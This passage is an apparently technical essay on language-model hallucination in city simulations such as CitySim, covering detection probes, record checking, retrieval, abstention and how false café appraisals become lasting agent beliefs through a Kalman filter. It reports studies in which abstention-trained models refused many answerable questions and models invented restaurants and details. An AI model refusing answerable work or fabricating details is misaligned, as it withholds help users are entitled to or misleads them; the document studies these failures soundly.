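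They classified an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. For example, naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace was an associated error, while naming Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston was unassociated. This division is rough, because many correct answers must also fall below that average.

The table shows how Llama's answers varied with the popularity of the person, measured by Wikipedia page views.

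| Popularity | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% |

These are shares of all answers, so unassociated errors made up about 99% of the errors about the least popular people and 71% of those about the most popular.

In the model's later layers, the vectors for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while those for associated errors overlapped with those for correct answers. All the detectors Cheang and colleagues tried were much better at finding unassociated errors than associated ones. The figures below are AUROCs for Llama.

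| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The same overlap limits attempts to train a model to abstain. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, Llama refused to answer 82% of new questions that had led to such errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for that type to only 33%.

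Probes should work fairly well for the café, since most errors about an obscure place should be the kind they detect easily. A probe that detects missing recall should also flag the claim that the café closes on Mondays if the model guessed correctly, whereas a test of truth would not.

Errors about a new branch of a worldwide coffee chain are harder to detect, because they are more likely to be associated errors, which probes often miss. Lakeview may be a similar case. Cheang and colleagues left out facts that a model could often guess from the wording of a name, so their results do not cover it. But blocking attention to the name would probably change the model's answer about the view considerably, and by their test the lake would then count as an associated error.

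### Checking against outside records

Checking a description against an outside record can expose an invented detail, such as a lake that doesn't exist, even when the model repeats it consistently. The record could be a map listing, a business register or a set of reviews. The checker splits the description into claims, as FActScore does, searches for evidence on each one, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or no record found.

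If the café's map listing has no menu, for example, the verdict on the cheesecake would be "no record found".

The absence of a record is stronger evidence that a detail is invented when the records are more complete. Suppose a model writes 100 details about a famous restaurant, of which 50 are true and 50 are invented. The records cover 90% of the true details and contradict none of the invented ones. The checker then finds no record for 5 true details and 50 invented ones, so 91% of the details without a record are invented. Now suppose the model writes the same mix of details about an obscure café, and the records cover only 10% of the true ones. The checker finds no record for 45 true details and 50 invented ones, so only 53% of the details without a record are invented, barely more than the 50% among all the details.

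A checker that treats "no record found" as an error will reject many true details about obscure places, but accepting those details will let through nearly all the fabricated ones too. It is better to report "no record found" as a separate result and let the developer decide what to do with unconfirmed details.

The labels used to train Obeso and colleagues' probes do not separate fabricated details from true ones that are hard to confirm. The researchers instructed Claude to label obscure claims it could not confirm as "insufficient information", and they counted that label as hallucinated. A probe trained on these labels may learn to flag true details simply because little about them is online. The 15.8% rate of wrong flags came from Wikipedia material, which is easier to confirm than details about a side-street café.

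Good records of a subject, where they exist, help detect fabricated details. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the repeated samples in their detector with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article, the correlation between its scores and human scores rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

Checking with another language model, without any records, is less reliable. Qiu and colleagues gave 14 models short factual texts, half of which contained altered facts. One altered text linked the streaming service Samsung TV Plus with webOS, LG's operating system. The models could answer "uncertain" for half a point, so always choosing that answer would have scored 50%. On English texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.3%, while most of the others scored between 50% and 70%.

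Finding the altered words was even harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.43, where 1 means marking every altered phrase and nothing else. Web search improved the average results of five Qwen3 models, but the stronger ones gained little, and irrelevant or incomplete search results limited the benefit. These texts came from Wikipedia and question sets, so a checking model had often learned something about their subjects, but it would usually have nothing to check a claim about the café against.

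Reviewing a simulation's log afterwards may not work well either. When Qiu and colleagues altered records of agents' plans, tool calls and results, the best score for spotting an altered record was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese.

### Choosing a detector for a simulation

Some of these methods require too many extra model calls for a simulation that already makes many. Suppose a small run produces 2,000 appraisals with five sentences each. SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples needs 20 more appraisals and 100 judgements for each original, or 240,000 extra calls. With four samples, it needs 48,000. A probe on the model that writes the appraisals needs no extra calls, while a probe on a second model that reads the finished text needs 2,000.

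Looking up records can also take little computation, because a program needs to fetch each place's record only once, however many agents visit. The program still has to compare every claim about the place with that record.

The best approach is probably to run a probe on every appraisal and to check details that affect where agents go, such as prices and opening hours, against records. The developer could use repeated sampling only for a small audit. The developer should first test the probe on appraisals with known errors, because the studies above used factual questions and passages, and none had a model speak as a character, such as an office worker who has just eaten lunch.

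Obeso and colleagues report that their best probes caught about 70% of hallucinated details in long text at a false-positive rate of 10%. The table uses those rates to calculate false alarms among 10,000 details, first for well-known places, where 10% of the details are fabricated, and then for obscure places, where 50% are. The 50% figure is close to the share of GPT-5's claims about obscure rivers that Braslavski and colleagues' checker could not support.

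| | Well-known places | Obscure places |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated details | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Fabricated and flagged | 700 | 3,500 |
| Sound but flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 44% | 88% |
| Fabricated details that pass | 300 | 1,500 |
| Share of passed details that are fabricated | 3.6% | 25% |

For well-known places, more than half of the flags are false alarms, so deleting every flagged detail would remove more accurate details than fabricated ones. For obscure places, most flags are correct and deleting the flagged details makes sense, but a quarter of the remaining details would still be fabricated.

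## Supplying real information, and what it does not fix

Deleting the doubtful details from a description of an obscure café can leave very little text. A developer can instead give the model the café's map listing or reviews and have it base the description on them. Researchers call this grounding.

The usual way to find suitable text is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program splits a collection of documents into short passages. For each request, it searches the passages and pastes the best few into the model's prompt. Keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight, so "Lakeview" counts for more than "café". Embedding search converts the request and the passages into vectors and picks the passages whose vectors are most similar to the request's. It can match "closed on Mondays" with "not open at the start of the week".

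### Retrieving only for obscure entities

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested how much retrieval helps on PopQA. For each question, they searched Wikipedia and added the top paragraph to the prompt. The table shows the results for a version of GPT-3 with embedding search.

| Outcome | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
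| Correct with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Correct only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Correct only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong with and without retrieval | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, but in 10% of cases GPT-3 answered correctly from memory and incorrectly after reading the retrieved paragraph. The paragraph was usually unhelpful in those cases.

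Most of the benefit was on obscure entities. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 2.7 billion parameters did better with retrieval than GPT-3 did without it. On popular entities, GPT-3 did at least as well from memory. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed a simple rule:

retrieve only if the entity's page views are below a threshold

They set a separate threshold for each type of question, using a sample of questions with known answers. This matters because a model can often guess a person's country from their name but can't guess a film's director from its title. The best system that followed the rule answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than any system that treated all questions alike. The rule also saved money, since with keyword search GPT-3 needed retrieval for only 40% of questions.

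The accuracy figures are out of date, but the reasoning still applies. A café with six reviews would fall below any sensible threshold, so the program would always search for it. The rule does not cover what the model should do when the search finds nothing useful.

### Text that a model has but does not follow

Finding the right passage doesn't guarantee a correct description. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao and colleagues tested four models from 2024 with web search on and off. With search, three of them wrote slightly more descriptions that were fully correct, and the fourth wrote fewer.

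To find out why search helped so little, they read 119 claims that the checker had marked as unsupported, all from two of the models with search. In 44% of cases, the search had found the right text but the model had not followed it. For example, according to one passage, the creator of libGDX, a tool for making games, started work on a framework called AFX in 2009. The model gave 2009 as the date for libGDX itself. Another 28% were the checker's mistakes, and 18% came from web pages that contradicted each other. The search had failed in only 4%. Excluding the checker's mistakes, about 60% of the errors came from the model not following good text, so a better search engine would not have fixed most of them.

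Later models still make this kind of error, though it is unclear how often. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opening hours of three restaurants in its conversation history. The model's reply listed one of them, La Mimosa, as closed on Thursdays, although the record showed it was open.

A developer can tell the model to use only the supplied text, but this can also keep it from using what it correctly remembers. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with this instruction received three true but irrelevant passages per question. It abstained in all 147 runs, even on questions it could answer from memory. With ordinary search results, it was about six points less accurate than with no passages. For example, it no longer named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team when the search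 missed the relevant text. The instruction would suit the side-street café, because the model can recall almost nothing about it, but for a famous restaurant it would discard a lot of sound knowledge.

### Finding the right entity

A search can also return an accurate record of a different entity with the same name. English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues found 3,293 non-unique names among the roughly 41,000 rivers with an English article. They also found that less popular entities share their names more often. A description of the wrong Lakeview café could be accurate in every detail and come with a source.

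A chatbot has to infer from the conversation which Lakeview the user means, but a simulation's code already has the map point the agent visited. It can fetch the record by the place's identifier, or by its name and address, without any search.

Extra text can cause mistakes in fact-checking as well as in writing. The table shows how factual precision for English descriptions of obscure entities in RiDiC changed when Braslavski and colleagues gave their checker more evidence.

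| Type | Model | Entity's own page | With search results | With pages that link to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Rivers | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Rivers | GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Disasters | Llama 3 8B | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Disasters | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Disasters | GPT-5 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Cars | Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
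| Cars | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Cars | GPT-5 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The extra evidence usually raised the smaller models' scores slightly, but it lowered GPT-5's on disasters and cars. Search results did much more harm in Chinese, where GPT-5's score on obscure rivers fell from 0.35 to 0.15. The researchers think poor ranking of the passages may be the cause. When GPT-5 was given pages that link to the right article instead, its score fell only to 0.27, possibly because those pages are about the right river, while a search can return pages about something else with the same name.

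### When there is no record

If the café opened last month, there may be no record to retrieve. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested what models do in this situation in *DeclineCraft*. They took the wiki of the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025 and wrote 700 questions it could answer and 300 about things it covered only later. One of the 300 was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour.

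Gemma 4 31B replied that the text did not contain the answer and that it did not know whether copper horse armour existed. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, made up a figure of 8 points. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this last kind of answer a premise denial and do not count it as abstention, because something missing from old records may still exist. A model that denied the existence of a new café would make the same mistake.

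They tested 27 models, some of them both with and without a reasoning step. The table gives averages over all 40 combinations.

| Method | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two more searches on request | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One search made models much more likely to admit that they lacked the answer. If the search returns a list of four kinds of horse armour, for instance, a model can probably notice more easily that copper is missing. Further searches undid part of this gain and hardly improved accuracy. For example, after one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After searching again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer. Similarly, a model that keeps searching for a café might find the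 one next door and describe that instead. The experiment can't show whether the extra text or the repeated decision to search caused the harm.

Newer and larger models were not significantly better at abstaining. Training a small Qwen model to abstain raised its abstention rate on the unanswerable questions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered from the wiki.

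A record that covers only part of what the model must write about is probably more common than no record at all. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gives the example of a student who asks an admissions assistant about a degree, an English test score and a grade average, when the assistant's material covers only the degree and the test. A good assistant answers those two parts and says it can't answer the third, while a poor one makes up a plausible grade. The café's listing might give its seats and opening hours but no menu. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models given incomplete evidence added plausible content that the text did not support, while others abstained even when the text was sufficient.

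One way to handle this is to give the model a form with a line for each property, and to write "no record" on the line for the menu. The model can then have its visitor complain about the noise without naming a cheesecake. The form does not help if the record is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which a plausible false answer replaced the correct one, and concluded that instructions to abstain were not enough.

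### Restaurant recommendations in five US cities

*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) reports the largest test on real local businesses. Five models recommended restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Three were older models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two were newer (GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

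Each prompt described one of 320 made-up users, covering every combination of five household income levels, eight age groups, two sexes and four relationships to the neighbourhood, from resident to tourist. Each model answered 304 × 320 = 97,280 prompts. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's name and coordinates and requested ten restaurants within 5 km. It also instructed the model to return only names, so a model that had little information about the area's restaurants was not supposed to report this.

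The researchers then looked for each name in a 2024 database of real venues. They converted the names to vectors and counted a restaurant as a possible match if it met two conditions:

name similarity ≥ 0.9 and exp(−d/5) ≥ 0.135

Here d is the restaurant's distance in kilometres from the centre of the neighbourhood. The second condition allows distances up to about 10 km, but the researchers compared names only with venues within 5 km, so the result depends almost entirely on the name. They counted a name with no match as a hallucination.

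On average, 31.1% of the recommended restaurants had no match. The newer models did better, at 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna and 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the average gives each model equal weight, the three older ones must have averaged about 36%. Turning on web search significantly lowered GPT-6 Luna's rate in only two of the five cities.

These percentages count each different name once per neighbourhood, however many users received it, so they do not measure how often the model would recommend an invented restaurant to a user. Suppose a model makes 3,200 recommendations for a neighbourhood, naming 30 real restaurants 100 times each and 20 invented ones 10 times each. The rate would be 20/50, or 40%, but only about 6% of the recommendations would be for invented restaurants.

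### Which neighbourhoods fared worst

The rate varied a lot within cities. In New York, it was lowest in Manhattan and rose towards several outer neighbourhoods, and in Houston it rose from the centre outwards. Chen and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the rate changes with each neighbourhood feature when the others are held constant. The table shows the change when each feature increases by one standard deviation. These figures are correct only if the published coefficients are fractions of the rate, as their small standard errors suggest.

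| Feature of the neighbourhood | Change in the share of unmatched names |
|---|---|
| Visits to places that serve food | −9.8 points |
| Residents with a bachelor's degree | −5.3 points |
| Yelp reviews of a typical venue | −2.9 points |
| Population density | −1.3 points |
| Workers who walk to work | +1.8 points |
| Median household income | +4.4 points |

Models did worst where restaurants had few visitors and few reviews, which fits the earlier evidence on obscure entities. The income result is more surprising, because one might expect more text about restaurants in rich neighbourhoods. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that affluent, walkable areas may have more small, private or specialised restaurants that residents know well but rarely write about.

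The regression compares the incomes of neighbourhoods with the same share of graduates. Richer neighbourhoods usually have more graduates, and education has the opposite effect to income, so the income result does not show that rich neighbourhoods have more unmatched names overall.

### Does the matching overstate invention?

A name without a match may still come from a real restaurant. The restaurant may be missing from the database, or it may have opened after 2024, which the newer models could know about. It may also have closed before 2024, or be 6 km away. In these cases the recommendation may still be a poor one.

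Other errors make the rate too low. A model that answers "Starbucks" for any city neighbourhood will nearly always get a match, even if it has no information about the area. An invented name can also resemble a real one by chance, especially if it is made of common words, like "Golden Dragon". The study prompted only for names, so it can't detect a fabricated menu for a real restaurant.

Chen and colleagues repeated the matching with listings from 2026. The neighbourhood rates from the two years had a correlation of 0.986, so places with many unmatched names in one year also had many in the other. This is good evidence that the comparison between neighbourhoods is stable, but little evidence that 31.1% is correct. If the true rates in three neighbourhoods were 10%, 20% and 30%, and the matching gave 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation would be exactly 1. The paper gives no average rate for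 the 2026 listings. Checking a few hundred unmatched names by hand would be a better test of the 31.1% figure.

Gaps in the database could also explain part of the difference between neighbourhoods. If it omits more restaurants in places with few visitors, real restaurants there will more often be mistaken for invented ones. A newer edition with the same gaps would produce nearly the same ranking.

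### Choosing from a list of real restaurants

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues drew 100 real venues at random from within 5 km of each neighbourhood's centre and put their names and addresses in the prompt. They told the model to pick exactly ten of them and add no others. The share of invented restaurants fell to 0.0%.

A list in the prompt doesn't always work this well. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) reports that travel-planning agents occasionally include places that are missing from the database they were given, and *ItinBench* (2026) measures the share of travel plans with at least one detail from outside the supplied data. Copying ten names from a list is much simpler than planning a trip, however. Ordinary code can guarantee that only listed names are used by checking each name against the list and rejecting any that are not on it. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era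 of Large Language Models* (2026) describes other methods, such as limiting the model's output to identifiers of real items, or having the model produce only a vector and then finding the real item whose vector is closest.

The models' choices were uneven even with the list. On average, a model never chose 41.5% of the listed restaurants for any of the 320 users. If it had picked ten at random each time, the chance of never choosing a given restaurant would have been 0.9³²⁰, or about 2 in a quadrillion. The models' choices were bound to be more repetitive than random ones, because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer and many of the profiles were similar. But the models also tended to omit restaurants with fewer Yelp reviews. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of reviews (on a logarithmic scale) raised the odds that a model would choose a restaurant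 at least once by 39%, while the same increase in Yelp rating raised them by only 2%. Restaurants with more visits and higher prices also had better odds, though all these features together explained only a small part of the choices.

A café with six reviews would therefore be at a disadvantage even on a list of real places. Switching to another model might not help. In an earlier version of the study, which used three models, all three overlooked 31.9% of the restaurants that at least one of them overlooked.

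The user's profile affected the choices too. In the earlier version, the restaurants that models picked from the list for users with incomes above $200,000 had 106% higher spending per transaction and 38% fewer visits than those picked for users with incomes below $25,000. Some of this is sensible, because the prompt gave the income and richer people can spend more. But it means a verified list does not remove a model's assumptions about who eats where.

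### What the spending projection measures

Chen and colleagues also estimated how customers would move between restaurants if 10% of dining choices followed the models. For each restaurant, they calculated:

change in visits = 0.1 × (model share − real share) × total visits

The real share is the restaurant's fraction of all visits in the neighbourhood, estimated from mobile phone locations. The model share is its fraction of all the model's recommendations. The change in revenue is the change in visits multiplied by the median amount spent per transaction.

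Suppose a neighbourhood's restaurants receive 10,000 visits a month, of which 200 go to one café, and the model never recommends that café. The change is 0.1 × (0 − 0.02) × 10,000 = −20 visits. At $12 per visit, the café loses $240 a month. Any restaurant that the model never recommends loses 10% of its visits, because the projection assumes 10% of all dining choices pass to the model.

The paper's methods section does not specify which experiment supplied the recommendations. It was probably the one with the verified list, because the projection follows directly from an analysis of which listed restaurants the models overlooked. Either way, an invented restaurant can't enter the calculation because it has no recorded visits or prices. The projection therefore measures how models choose among real restaurants, and none of the projected losses comes from fabrication.

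The main result is a shift from chains and fast food to independent restaurants with table service. In the earlier, three-model version, an average McDonald's lost about $41,400 a year, an average café lost about $3,300, and an average independent restaurant gained about $12,100. These figures depend heavily on assuming that people would consult a model equally often for every kind of meal. Somebody who wants a burger on the way home is unlikely to ask a chatbot where to go, so the estimated loss for McDonald's is probably too large.

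### Sources written by machines

All these methods assume that the supplied text is reliable, but a language model may have written some of it. In June 2026, Techdirt republished a post by Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, about a website called News-USA Today. Within two months, the site had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts, including a "Sarah Chen" and a "Javier Morales". The EFF tried to contact the site and got no answer. The site then quoted a nonexistent EFF executive director named Jared Cohen. Richman has no direct proof that a language model wrote the articles, but they fit a pattern of AI-generated news that the EFF had described the year before.

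A retrieval system asked about Javier Morales of the EFF could find one of these articles and cite it in its answer. A fact-checker searching the web might find the same article and mark the claim as supported. The tour company's article about the Weldborough Hot Springs could have misled both in the same way while it was online. Official documents are not always more reliable. Techdirt also reported in May 2026 that South Africa had used AI to write a policy on AI, that the policy's citations were fake, and that the country had withdrawn it.

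Comparing several pages helps only if they are independent, since one site can copy a fabrication from another. Records from people with direct knowledge, such as the EFF's own staff list or a listing that the café's owner maintains, are safer. This matters most for obscure places, which have little other text to outweigh a false page. For example, a single machine-written review of the side-street café would be one of only seven.

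## How a false description becomes an agent's belief

A simulation can store an invented detail about a café in an agent's memory and use it in later decisions, whereas the damage from a chatbot's invention often ends with the conversation. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) reports an early example of an agent with false knowledge in Smallville, a video-game town where ChatGPT played 25 residents for two simulated days. In interviews at the end, a resident named Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who "authored Wealth of Nations", a book by the 18th-century economist of the same name.

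This looks like what Cheang and colleagues call an associated hallucination, because the training text strongly links the name to the book. Another resident, Isabella, made an error closer to fabrication. She knew that Sam was running for mayor, but added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", although she and Sam had never discussed this.

When the researchers asked Smallville's residents whether they knew each other, 6 of 453 answers (1.3%) were hallucinated. The researchers could check these answers because each agent's memory recorded whom it had met. No such record covers facts about the outside world, so the 1.3% figure is weak evidence of how often an agent would misdescribe a real café.

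Smallville's code stored each agent's experiences as sentences with timestamps. Before a decision, it gave every sentence a score and put the highest-scoring ones in the prompt:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term ran from 0 to 1. Recency fell by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the code had last retrieved the sentence, so sentences retrieved often kept a high recency score. Two or three times a day, the code also prompted the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories, and it stored those conclusions as memories too. A false sentence could therefore lead to a false conclusion. Yuriko's claim probably had no such effect, because it came up in an interview after the two days ended.

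A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that hallucinations caused notable inaccuracies in its generative agents, but that some made the simulation more realistic by filling gaps in the story. Filling gaps this way is reasonable in an invented town, but harder to defend in a simulation of Tokyo, where the made-up details concern real businesses.

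### What the model receives during a visit

CitySim's agents have a similar log of events and conclusions, plus a separate spatial memory. This memory stores four beliefs about each place as scores for price, atmosphere, satisfaction and convenience, where 0.5 is neutral. A high price score presumably means good value, since the simulator later averages all four scores to measure how attractive the place is.

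When the 34-year-old office worker visits the side-street café at lunchtime, the appraisal prompt contains the agent's persona, current activity and emotional state, and a description of the café. The model returns an assessment on several dimensions, with its reasoning.

The CitySim preprint does not include this prompt or specify what the POI description contains. The model can base its appraisal on details such as eight counter seats, lunchtime noise and curry if the description mentions them, but if it has only a name, a category and an address, it must stay vague or invent something. The invented appraisals that Bougie and Watanabe saw suggest that some descriptions left a lot out.

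In Smallville, some agents made mistakes when a location's description left out a relevant fact. The college dormitory had a bathroom for one person, but some agents assumed it held several, as dormitory bathrooms usually do, and walked in while it was occupied. A few agents also entered shops after the 5 pm closing time. Park and colleagues suggest adding such facts to each location's description, for example by calling the room a "one-person bathroom". A CitySim developer could likewise add "eight seats, closed Mondays" to the café's description.

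A developer might have a language model write the missing descriptions. Ye, Bougie and colleagues did this for an earlier simulator in *MobileCity* (2025), generating descriptions of venues from the names of buildings. Their city of 18 buildings and 68 venues was imaginary, so the descriptions became part of the setting and could not be false. The same method applied to real cafés in Tokyo would put fabricated details into the prompt before the first agent arrived. Nothing in the CitySim preprint indicates that CitySim uses this method.

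*When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (2026) describes an independent reconstruction of CitySim. After each visit, a model estimates the four scores from the agent's profile and the "POI context". The reconstruction uses the same constants as the original, so it is useful for checking how to read the original equations.

### From an appraisal to a stored score

CitySim combines each new appraisal with the agent's existing belief using a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements. Engineers use it to track a vehicle's position from imprecise GPS readings, for example. The filter stores an estimate and its uncertainty, u. A new measurement moves the estimate a long way if u is large and only slightly if u is small:

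K = u / (u + 0.2)

new belief = K × appraisal + (1 − K) × old belief

new u = (1 − K) × u

K is the gain, and 0.2 is the assumed noise in an appraisal. The uncertainty starts at 0.25. These equations match the standard filter if both numbers are variances (average squared errors).

Suppose the café's atmosphere at lunchtime deserves a score of 0.4, because it is cramped and noisy. The model instead writes about a quiet upstairs room with sofas and gives it 0.9. The first gain is 0.25 / 0.45, or 0.556, so the belief rises from the neutral 0.5 to:

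0.556 × 0.9 + 0.444 × 0.5 = 0.722

The uncertainty falls to 0.111. If the agent returns the next day and the model produces the same false appraisal, the belief rises to 0.786, not counting the small daily decay described below. The table continues the calculation.

| False appraisals of 0.9 | Gain | Belief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.722 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 0.786 | 0.071 |
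| 3 | 0.263 | 0.816 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.093 | 0.870 | 0.019 |

The starting belief was 0.1 too high. After ten visits it was 0.47 too high, but the stored uncertainty had fallen to less than a tenth of its original value.

### Why more visits do not correct the error

The filter treats the errors in different appraisals as independent. Errors in readings from some instruments are roughly independent. If one GPS reading is too far east and the next too far west, their average is probably closer to the truth than either reading. The filter's uncertainty should therefore shrink as such readings accumulate.

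Repeated appraisals from one language model are different, because the same name and description can lead to the same guess each time, as with the imaginary lake at Lakeview. The agent's mood and activity may change, and sampling adds some variation, but these affect only part of the error. An appraisal can be written as:

appraisal = true score + shared error + new error

Averaging many appraisals cancels the errors that are new each time but leaves the shared one. In the example, the true score is 0.4 and the shared error is 0.5, so the agent's belief approaches 0.9 as its visits accumulate.

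The size of the problem depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If each appraisal's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of an average of n appraisals is:

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With v = 0.2 and independent errors (ρ = 0), ten appraisals reduce the variance to 0.02. With a correlation of 0.8, they reduce it only to 0.164, and further visits cannot bring it below 0.16. Ten appraisals are then equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has published the correlation for CitySim, so 0.8 is only an illustration. The correlation would be close to 1 for the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

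Giving agents different personas, such as an office worker and a retired teacher, may change their reasons for an opinion more than the description behind it, and so may do little to make their descriptive errors independent. *Analyzing Persona Effects in Generated Explanations from Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026) gives some evidence of this from 59,808 annotations of urban scenes, most of them by 1,200 agents with personas. The agents' captions were very similar across personas, and the tags they chose for their perceptions did not differ significantly, but their justifications varied with socioeconomic and political attributes. The agents were describing scenes supplied to them, so the similarity of their captions was partly a sign of accuracy, whereas a model describing an unknown café has no picture to work from.

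If this also holds for appraisals, a large population won't cancel the error either. A thousand agents who each visit the café once could all form similar beliefs about the upstairs room without ever talking to each other.

The small uncertainty also makes a false belief hard to correct. Suppose that after ten false appraisals the developer adds the café's real details to the prompt, and the model returns an accurate score of 0.4. The gain is only 0.085, so the belief falls from 0.870 to 0.831. On a first visit, the same appraisal would have lowered the belief from 0.5 to 0.444, close to the true score.

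One possible remedy is to keep the uncertainty at or above a minimum, such as the 0.16 in the example above. The gain would then stay at 0.44 or higher, so a single appraisal would move the belief a long way, whether that appraisal was accurate or false. A better rule would be to count a repeated appraisal as new evidence only if the prompt contains new information about the café, such as a menu or a recent review.

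### Daily decay

CitySim also moves every belief slightly towards neutral at the end of each simulated day, to represent forgetting and changes in the city:

new belief = 0.97 × old belief + 0.03 × 0.5

If the agent visits the café once and never returns, the false 0.222 rise in its belief shrinks by 3% a day. Half of it remains after about 23 days and 40% after 30 days, when the belief is 0.589. Decay limits how long an error lasts, but it weakens correct beliefs at the same rate.

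In the printed equations, decay changes the belief but not its uncertainty. A Kalman filter usually adds uncertainty between measurements, because the thing being measured may have changed. Without that step, CitySim's gain keeps falling while the daily pull towards 0.5 stays constant. If the agent visits the café every week and always gets a false appraisal of 0.9, its belief peaks at about 0.76 on the third visit and falls to 0.67 by the tenth. This belief is less wrong than the one in the table above, but only by accident, because a café that deserved 0.9 would also end up at 0.67.

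To help set an agent's long-term goals, CitySim calculates the share of places visited in the last 30 days whose satisfaction score is above 0.5. A belief that starts above 0.5 never decays below it, so the place still counts after the belief has faded. One invented compliment about the food would count for the whole 30 days, as much as a score of 0.9 from a restaurant the agent really should like.

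### Transfer to places the agent has not visited

Before an agent first visits a café, CitySim estimates the agent's opinion of it by averaging the agent's beliefs about the ten most similar places it has visited, as measured by comparing embeddings. The preprint also gives 0.5 as the starting belief for unvisited places, which may apply when an agent has visited no similar places.

If one of the ten places is the side-street café at 0.722 and the others are at 0.5, the average is 0.522. The false appraisal raises the agent's opinion of an unvisited café by only 0.022.

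The effect is much larger if the errors point in the same direction. For example, stock details such as sofas and homemade cake would make most obscure cafés sound better than they are. If all ten places had received one false appraisal of 0.9, an unvisited café would start at 0.722. A further false appraisal on the first visit would raise that value to 0.821, assuming the initial uncertainty of 0.25 that *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* uses for unvisited places.

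The reconstruction also recalculates a place's embedding after each update to its beliefs. If the embedded text includes the new scores, a false appraisal could affect which places the code treats as similar.

### How the belief affects the next choice

When the agent next wants a coffee, CitySim first asks the model which area to visit, based partly on a list of popular areas nearby. It then selects up to 200 candidate POIs in that area and gives each one a weight:

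weight = (b + 0.001) / D^(1 + 2(b − 0.5))

b is the average of the four beliefs and D is the distance. A POI's chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the total weight of all candidates. This is a gravity model, a common way to predict travel. It predicts more visitors for places that are more attractive or closer.

Suppose all four of the café's scores have risen to 0.722, and its only rival is another café at the same distance with a neutral belief. At a distance of 1, the distance term is 1 and has no effect. The weights are 0.723 and 0.501, so the café's share rises from 50% to 59%. If only the atmosphere score is inflated, b rises to 0.556 and the share to 53%. Among 200 equally distant candidates, inflating all four scores raises the café's chance from 0.50% to 0.72%, which is still small but is a 44% increase in its share of visits.

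The formula gives odd results at greater distances. Belief also appears in the exponent, so distance reduces the weight of a well-liked place more than that of a neutral one. The table gives the café's chance of being chosen over its neutral rival when both are equally far away.

| Distance | Chance with a belief of 0.722 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 34% |

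Beyond a distance of about 2.3, the inflated belief makes the agent less likely to choose the café. Dislike can make the agent more likely to choose a distant café. At a distance of 5, a café with a belief of 0.2 gets a slightly higher weight than a neutral one.

The preprint does not give the units of distance, and the effect of the false belief depends on them. For two cafés 500 metres away, D is 0.5 if the code works in kilometres, and the false belief raises the café's chance from 50% to 66%. If the code works in metres, D is 500 and the same belief lowers the chance to 8%.

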